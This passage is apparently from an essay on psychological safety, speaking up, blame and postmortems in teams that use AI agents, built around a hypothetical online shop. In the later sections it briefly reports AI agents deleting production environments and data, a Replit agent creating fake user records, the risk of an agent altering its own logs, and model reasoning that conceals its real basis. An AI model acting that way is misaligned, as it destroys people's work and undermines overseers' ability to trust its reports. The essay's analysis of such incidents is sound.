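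The incident commander is probably the hardest person to contradict, since the role exists to settle arguments quickly. In PagerDuty's training guide, commanders ask whether there are any strong objections before they act. This is better than asking whether everyone agrees, because it invites disagreement without requiring a vote. The commander still has to give people enough time to answer, especially when they are typing.

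### Crew resource management

Aviation has the longest experience of training people to voice concerns. On December 28, 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The other crew members had mentioned the fuel, but investigators concluded that they had either not fully grasped how serious the situation was or failed to convey their concern to the captain.

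NASA held a workshop on the problem in 1979, and United began a training programme in 1981. The approach became known as crew resource management (CRM). It teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them by briefing one another, sharing the work, checking each other's actions and speaking up when something looks wrong. Captains still make the final decision, but CRM trains them to ask about the crew's doubts and respond to them.

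One technique gives junior people a series of increasingly direct things to say. Robert Besco, a retired airline captain, proposed a version in the 1990s called PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Suppose Helen wants to restart all 20 recommendations servers at once and Idris thinks this will take checkout down again:

| Step | What Idris could say |
|---|---|
| Probe | "What happens to the database when all 20 servers reconnect?" |
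| Alert | "They may use up the connections again and take checkout down." |
| Challenge | "We should restart them two at a time instead." |
| Emergency | "Stop. I'm cancelling the restart." |

The first step is easy for Idris, and Helen may change her mind without anyone contradicting her. The sequence also keeps him from hinting politely until it is too late. If the restart has already begun, he should go straight to the last step.

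CRM changes how people behave in training. A 2008 meta-analysis by Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on participants' attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on their knowledge. It is much harder to show that CRM prevents crashes, because crashes are rare and airlines have made many other safety improvements since 1981.

The effect of training on deaths is easier to measure in surgery, where deaths are more common. Neily and colleagues (2010) studied 108 US veterans' hospitals, 74 of which had introduced team training based on CRM. Surgical deaths fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and 7% in the others. The study was not randomized, and the training also included briefings guided by checklists, so speaking up may not explain the whole difference. The study is still some of the best evidence that this kind of training can affect serious outcomes.

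However, the problem may be that people aren't listened to, rather than that they don't speak up. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) examined cockpit transcripts from 172 aviation accidents and found that crew members had raised safety concerns in all but two. They argue that training should pay more attention to whether people listen. The transcripts show that speaking up often isn't enough, but they can't show how often it works, because the sample leaves out flights on which someone spoke up and prevented an accident.

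An online shop could copy parts of crew resource management (CRM) with little effort. Helen could begin each incident response by saying that she expects to be wrong about something and wants to hear about it, and game days could include a commander who deliberately gives a bad order. Pilots practise these skills repeatedly in simulators, so a single lecture for engineers probably won't do as much. None of these studies tested whether training a software team shortened its outages.

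### Rejecting an agent's advice

It should be easier to contradict an agent than a commander, since an agent has no feelings to hurt and no say in anyone's promotion, but the people who bought the agent may take offence and may influence promotions. If managers have announced that the agent will halve the time engineers spend on outages, Ruth may worry that rejecting its advice will look like resistance to the project. A usage target, like the one Amazon reportedly set, could add to that pressure.

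IT Brew's *How to build a strong AI culture* reports that 83% of the knowledge workers and IT leaders in a GoTo survey feared being blamed or fired for a mistake involving AI. Thirty-one percent of employees felt an unspoken pressure to keep quiet about such mistakes, and another 14% had reported an AI error to a leader who told them to keep it secret. GoTo sells IT software, and fear of blame can range from mild unease to dread. The 14% figure is more worrying because it measures something that happened rather than a feeling.

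Doubts can also remain hidden without anyone suppressing them. IT-Online's *Mind the AI trust gap* (2026) reports that only 38% of employers in research by the Top Employers Institute, which certifies companies for how they manage staff, involved employees in discussions about AI. The institute's Sandra Botha says people rarely announce that they distrust a system, and instead double-check its output or find a way around it. An on-call engineer should double-check. But if Ruth quietly ignores the agent's diagnoses because they are usually wrong, the people who maintain the agent will not find out, and Maya may go on believing its diagnoses.

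### Admitting that nobody understands the code

Before coding agents, the person who released a change could usually explain it. Now Maya may release code that an agent wrote and that she only skimmed. If that code is involved in an outage and Helen asks what it does, "I don't know" is a useful answer, because Helen can then roll back the change instead of waiting for an explanation. If Maya bluffs, the team could spend 20 minutes investigating the wrong thing.

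AI may be making it harder for workers to admit gaps in their knowledge, according to a survey described in *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (Canadian HR Reporter, 2026). One possible reason is that colleagues assume anyone with an AI assistant can find the answer. Specialists feel pressure too. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that people working in AI keep quiet about safety concerns for fear of harming their reputations.

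The shop could ask everyone who releases a change to record whether a person can explain it in detail. Maya would then admit that she didn't understand a change on a quiet afternoon, when admitting it is easier for her. But if managers used the record to criticise people, they would soon start claiming to understand changes they didn't.

### Asking an AI instead of a colleague

During an outage, Maya can ask an agent ten basic questions without interrupting anybody or looking foolish. This is useful, particularly for new engineers. But when she asks a colleague instead, the colleague also learns what she doesn't know. If she privately asks the agent what "payment timed out" means, Helen won't realise that Maya is lost, and Tomasz won't get the chance to say that the message is misleading.

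In a *Harvard Business Review* article, published in Spanish by Infobae as *Qué deben saber los líderes sobre la IA y la seguridad psicológica* (2026), Edmondson and a co-author describe a related habit in which employees use AI to raise concerns they don't dare to raise themselves, for example by presenting an objection as something the AI came up with. The concern gets a hearing and the employee takes no risk, but managers may wrongly conclude that people feel free to speak. The article is based on what the two have observed at work and in research, and it does not measure how common the habit is.

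They also see better uses for AI. Someone can try out an argument on it before making it in person, and a leader can ask it for the strongest objections to a decision, since subordinates tend to soften theirs. Helen could ask for objections this way before approving a restart, but that would be a poor replacement for asking Idris, who might know something that isn't in the agent's data.

### Does adopting AI lower psychological safety?

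Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *The dark side of artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed several hundred employees of South Korean companies three times. Employees who reported more AI adoption at work tended to report less psychological safety, and those with less psychological safety tended to report more symptoms of depression. The link between AI adoption and lower psychological safety was weaker among people who considered their leaders ethical. Verdict attributes the effect mainly to the uncertainty AI brings to people's work.

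Measuring at three points is better than asking everything at once, but it does not establish that AI caused the difference. A company in trouble might adopt AI and lay people off in the same year, and employees who already feel unsafe may pay more attention to AI. The study also does not distinguish between kinds of AI, although an agent that gathers evidence at 2 a.m. may affect people differently from software that ranks their performance. According to PsyPost, the researchers acknowledge that AI could also reduce stress by taking over tedious work.

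Infosys (2025) announced a survey of about 500 business leaders, conducted with MIT Technology Review Insights, in which 83% believed that psychological safety directly affects the success of their companies' AI projects. In the same survey, 84% said they had seen a link between psychological safety and better results from AI, according to IMD's *Europe AI teardown*. Infosys sponsored the research and sells AI services. The leaders also reported high levels of psychological safety at work, but they have the least to fear from speaking up. The survey collected their opinions about success without measuring it.

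None of these studies followed an on-call team before and after it started using an agent. A company could do this by recording how often engineers reject the agent's advice, how long they wait before calling for help, and whether new and experienced engineers differ in either. These records would be more informative than an annual survey asking engineers whether they feel safe.

### When safety is not enough

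A team can probably have too much psychological safety for some kinds of work. In 2023 Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported that very high psychological safety was associated with worse performance on routine tasks, and that this was less of a problem where team members held one another accountable. Edmondson had already pointed out that discussing and experimenting take time and may not help when a task has fixed steps. For example, a team doesn't need to debate a runbook that has worked 50 times before following it.

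Psychological safety can also protect bad habits. In an experiment with student teams, Matthew Pearsall and Aleksander Ellis found that teams inclined to judge actions by their results cheated more when psychological safety was high, presumably because members felt able to suggest it. On-call engineers might similarly feel safe enough to joke that none of them reads the logs before approving a restart. Such an admission is useful only if someone then acts on it.

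People also need to notice a problem before they can mention it. Neither copilot on Air France 447 mentioned the stall warning, but fear may not have been the reason. The programmers who missed defects in Dissanayake's experiment mostly felt confident about the code, so they had no doubts to raise. Practice and better information would help in these cases, but a friendlier team might not.

Finally, people may speak up and find that nothing changes. Anita Tucker and Edmondson studied nurses at nine hospitals. For 93% of the problems the nurses met, they found a workaround and didn't tell anyone who could prevent the problem from happening again. The nurses were capable and committed, but they had little time, and their workplaces valued solving problems alone. An engineer who reports the same faulty alert every month and never gets time to fix it will eventually stop reporting it, however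 kindly Helen responds. To be a useful check on the agent, Maya needs permission to stop it, enough knowledge to tell when she should, and colleagues who will look at the servers before deciding whether she was right.

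## Blame and responsibility after a failure

How a company treats people after one outage affects what they will admit in the next. Suppose the London shop now lets its agent restart databases if an engineer approves. At 4:12 one morning, checkout is slow, and the agent asks to restart a spare copy of the orders database. Ruth reads the summary and approves the restart 20 seconds later. But that copy is now the live database, because Idris swapped the two a week ago and nobody updated the inventory the agent used. Checkout goes down for 40 minutes.

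By breakfast, people want to know whose fault it was. That could mean any of four things:

| Question | Answer for this outage |
|---|---|
| What caused it? | The swap, the outdated inventory, the agent's reliance on it, permission to restart a live database, and Ruth's approval |
| Who is answerable? | Mainly the manager who decided how the agent would work, although Ruth should explain her own part |
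| Who is legally liable? | Probably the shop, if anyone, since English employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work |
| What should change? | Software should block restarts of any database that is taking orders |

Arguments about blame often go wrong when somebody identifies a cause and assumes that this also settles who is answerable or liable. Ruth's approval helped cause the failure, but that doesn't make her the right person to answer for the agent's permissions. The agent also helped cause it, but it can't be answerable or liable, because it can't compensate anyone and punishing it would achieve nothing.

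### Judging a decision after the result

Everyone who investigates the restart already knows that the database was live. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, found that telling people how an event had ended made that ending seem more likely to them and changed which facts they thought relevant. They were mostly unaware of the effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

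Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by its result. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands marked the trainees' decisions in six written cases. Each case had two versions, which differed only in a final sentence saying whether the patient did well. The same decisions averaged 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, where a mark of 5 or below meant insufficient. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024) found both errors among emergency doctors and GPs in three of four cases. In the fourth, the bad outcome was rare, and doctors seem to have recognised that whichever ending they read.

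Investigators can counter these biases by asking why an action made sense at the time. The question is based on local rationality, the idea that people do what seems reasonable given their knowledge, goals and attention at that moment. Ruth knew that checkout was slow, that the summary read "spare", and that the agent's last 60 restarts had been sound. She should have checked which database was live, but writing that down does not explain why she didn't, and the next engineer could easily make the same mistake.

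Local rationality explains an action without excusing it. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argued that accidents happen because people believe the bad outcome is impossible, unconnected to what they are doing, or a risk well worth taking. A reckless engineer could also believe that a risk is well worth taking.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who had limited control over an automated system but are blamed when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

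One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. They had no direct indicator of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

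The other case is Air France 447, where American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed probes on this model and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. Elish adds that under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. US law also makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does.

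Two accidents and a selection of headlines cannot show how often this happens. Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this was partly because the accidents came to light slowly, after inquiries had implicated the manufacturer, and partly because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. An on-call engineer is in a worse position on both counts, since customers notice an outage immediately and the engineer's name is in the approval log.

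The main objection is that operators are sometimes at fault. Elish accepts that operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. A person can also do a job badly even when the job is badly designed. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety braking was off while that software was driving. But the safety driver was looking down, and police concluded that she had probably been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She seems to deserve some blame, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching for rare failures, which people do poorly.

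The conditions Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight can also help us judge how much blame is fair. Ruth had the power to refuse the restart, but the information in front of her was wrong. If her screen had shown that the database was taking 90 orders a minute, and she had approved the restart anyway to get back to bed, she would deserve much more of the blame.

### Amazon and "user error"

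When Amazon attributed the Cost Explorer outage to "user error" and not AI, it appeared to be putting its own engineers in the crumple zone. But its reasoning does offer a good reason to change permissions first. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, so correcting the role removes that danger for every tool, whereas withdrawing Kiro would have left it in place.

But this reasoning does not show that AI played no part. Drivers sometimes skid on dry roads, but ice can still be the reason a particular driver skidded. Narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, and so would a less drastic choice by Kiro. The broad permissions and Kiro's choice were therefore both causes, just as the configuration change and the warehouse job both caused the shop's first checkout outage. "User error" and "unsafe tool design" can also both be true, because a tool is unsafe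 if its design lets one ordinary user mistake delete a production environment.

Amazon came close to accepting this in March, after the incident involving the outdated wiki. The company said the cause was "unrelated to AI", but also that an engineer had followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice and that "our systems allowed" the error to have too broad an impact. These claims are consistent only if "the cause" means what let the error spread and excludes what started it.

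Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of defending its AI's reputation more vigorously than its engineers'. Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, could not recall AWS publishing a similar rebuttal after an ordinary outage. This is weak evidence, because a company has an obvious reason to talk about AI when a newspaper accuses it of an AI failure. But Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in who gets the blame. Its repairs were fairer than its rebuttal, because it added peer review for production access and updated its internal guidance, which it would hardly have needed to do if careless users were the whole problem.

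### Blameless postmortems

In a blameless postmortem, people whose actions contributed to an outage can describe those actions in detail without fear of punishment. John Allspaw described Etsy's version in a 2012 post, which he later republished on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers explain what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed.

Not reprimanding Ruth is practical as well as kind. Only Ruth knows that she saw the word "spare" and stopped reading. If she expects a reprimand, she may say only that she followed the procedure, and the shop will not learn that its approval screen is misleading. Allspaw describes a cycle in which punishment makes engineers keep quiet, so managers understand less about how people really work and errors become more likely.

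Google's *Postmortem Culture* adds a rule that writers should assume everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. It gives the example of an engineer whose release took down a critical service. The engineer rolled the release back within four minutes and later received two bonuses from colleagues and a round of applause at a company meeting.

Under a blameless approach, Allspaw still expects engineers who made a mistake to help prevent the next one, since they know more about what went wrong than anyone else. But managers can also use blameless language to avoid responsibility for their own decisions. For example, "the approval process failed" could conceal a manager's decision not to pay for a better screen.

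A postmortem that avoids blame can still recommend the wrong thing. According to *Investigators are human too* (2025), most recommendations after serious incidents in healthcare are weak and aimed at individuals' behaviour, such as reminders, new policies and retraining. Reminding Ruth to read carefully would be one such recommendation.

### Just culture and recklessness

Assuming good intentions is a sensible default, but it will occasionally be wrong. Just culture is an attempt to protect people who make honest mistakes without protecting those who are reckless. Geraghty, in *Just Culture*, traces it to a 1997 book by the psychologist James Reason. David Marx later extended it to healthcare, using three categories of behaviour:

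| Behaviour | Example at the shop | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Ruth misreads a database's name | Support her and fix the display |
| At-risk behaviour | She has stopped opening the logs, as has everyone else on the team | Coach the team and find out why they skip the logs |
| Recklessness | She knows the database is live and approves the restart to get back to bed | Disciplinary action |

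These categories depend on what Ruth knew and chose, so she should get the same response whether checkout was down for 40 seconds or 40 minutes. Reason also recommended a substitution test, which asks whether a similarly qualified person in the same position would have done the same thing. The shop could show Ruth's approval screen to several engineers from other teams without telling them what happened. If most of them approve the restart, the shop should focus more on the screen than on Ruth.

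*Reconciling Safety and Safeguarding in Health and Social Care* (2025) notes that the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is harder to draw in practice, because professional groups may disagree about it and a severe outcome distorts people's judgement. Sidney Dekker therefore puts more weight on who draws the line than on where it is drawn. He prefers a restorative approach, which involves asking who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it. *Restorative Just Culture* (2024) criticises the more common alternative, a flowchart for deciding who is culpable, because it typically leads to warnings and suspensions.

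### Whether less punishment improves reporting or reliability

The best evidence on reporting comes from aviation. In 1997, Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose the contents of confidential safety reports under a freedom of information law. By 1998, it was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to the Danish Civil Aviation Administration (2007). In the Netherlands, incident reports from air traffic controllers fell by 50% after prosecutors brought a case against three controllers, even though the court did not punish them, as Moxon reported for FlightGlobal.

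Since 2001, Danish law has protected pilots and controllers from prosecution and discipline if they report an incident within 72 hours. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that this protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, and that an employer can still require retraining. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) records a rise of more than 75% in reports of flight occurrences over the first two years. However, the law also made reporting mandatory, so the protection may not explain the whole increase. The two earlier falls in reporting are better evidence that fear suppresses it, because they had no obvious explanation in a rule change, such as reporting becoming optional.

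More reports can help reduce accidents, but they do not necessarily do so. The Danish reports revealed many situations in which a plane or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway, and the authority acted on them.

Evidence from hospitals is less encouraging. For *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, Edwards (2018) surveyed 270 US hospitals, of which 211 had adopted just culture, according to HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals*. More than half of the hospitals reported that it had helped. But Edwards found no link between just culture and quality ratings, and no improvement in how punitive staff considered their hospital. Some hospitals may have adopted the policy without changing how managers behave.

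*Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* (Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 more recent studies. Staff in supportive, non-punitive cultures generally suffered less distress after an incident, which is a good reason to adopt such a culture. None of the studies followed staff over time to see whether they reported more incidents. In software, Google says with confidence that its postmortem culture has led to fewer outages, but publishes no comparison that would let anyone check.

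### What to record when an agent was involved

An ordinary postmortem might record that the agent proposed a restart and Ruth approved it at 4:12. That is accurate, and it makes Ruth look careless. A fuller record would include:

| What to record | What it would reveal about the restart |
|---|---|
| The instruction | The agent's task was to fix slow checkout, and nobody had told it to leave the live database alone |
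| Its permissions | It used a shared account that could restart any database |
| Its action log | It read the outdated inventory and never counted the database's connections |
| What the person saw | "Restart spare copy of orders database", with no sign of current orders |
| How long the person had | The request would have expired after two minutes, and Ruth used 20 seconds |

The last row needs both figures. If the request had expired after 20 seconds, the shop would need to fix a badly designed deadline. But Ruth had time left, which suggests that she saw no reason to look further.

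*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a security incident report should contain. Much of the list would suit an outage too. It includes the identity the agent used for each action, since the agent may have been acting with a user's permissions or its own. It also separates the autonomy that designers intended from the autonomy the agent had in practice. The shop's agent nominally had a human in the loop, but its own summary largely determined the outcome.

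*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also proposes keeping the exact model version and settings, everything the agent's tools returned, and the state of those tools before and after. Both lists concentrate on the agent, so a company should take particular care to save the approval screen as the engineer saw it, because a later reconstruction might use the corrected inventory and display the right name.

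These records can disappear. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that it had agreed with some customers to keep none. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent with enough access could also alter its own logs. The shop should therefore copy the logs somewhere the agent cannot write to. Full logs may contain customers' names and addresses, so most readers of the postmortem should get a redacted version.

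### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

If someone asked the agent why it chose that database, its answer would be new text based on the conversation, not a record of how it made the choice. The same was true of the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked. In a new session the next day, the model may not even have the original log.

Reasoning that the model wrote before acting is more useful, because it can reveal a false assumption such as "this is the spare copy". But Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions too, and justified it with arguments about the subject that almost never mentioned the pattern.

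An agent's statements of fact also need checking. According to Huang, Replit's agent created four thousand fake user records after deleting the real data.

People give unreliable explanations too, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared. But investigators can rerun an agent. The shop could run the same model on a test system 20 times with the original inputs and 20 times with only the outdated inventory corrected. If the agent chose the live database 17 times with the old inventory and never with the corrected one, the inventory was almost certainly a cause, whatever explanation the agent gave. The shop can't do this with Ruth, because she now knows the outcome. As soon as she has slept, and before she reads anyone else's account, the shop should ask her what she saw and expected.
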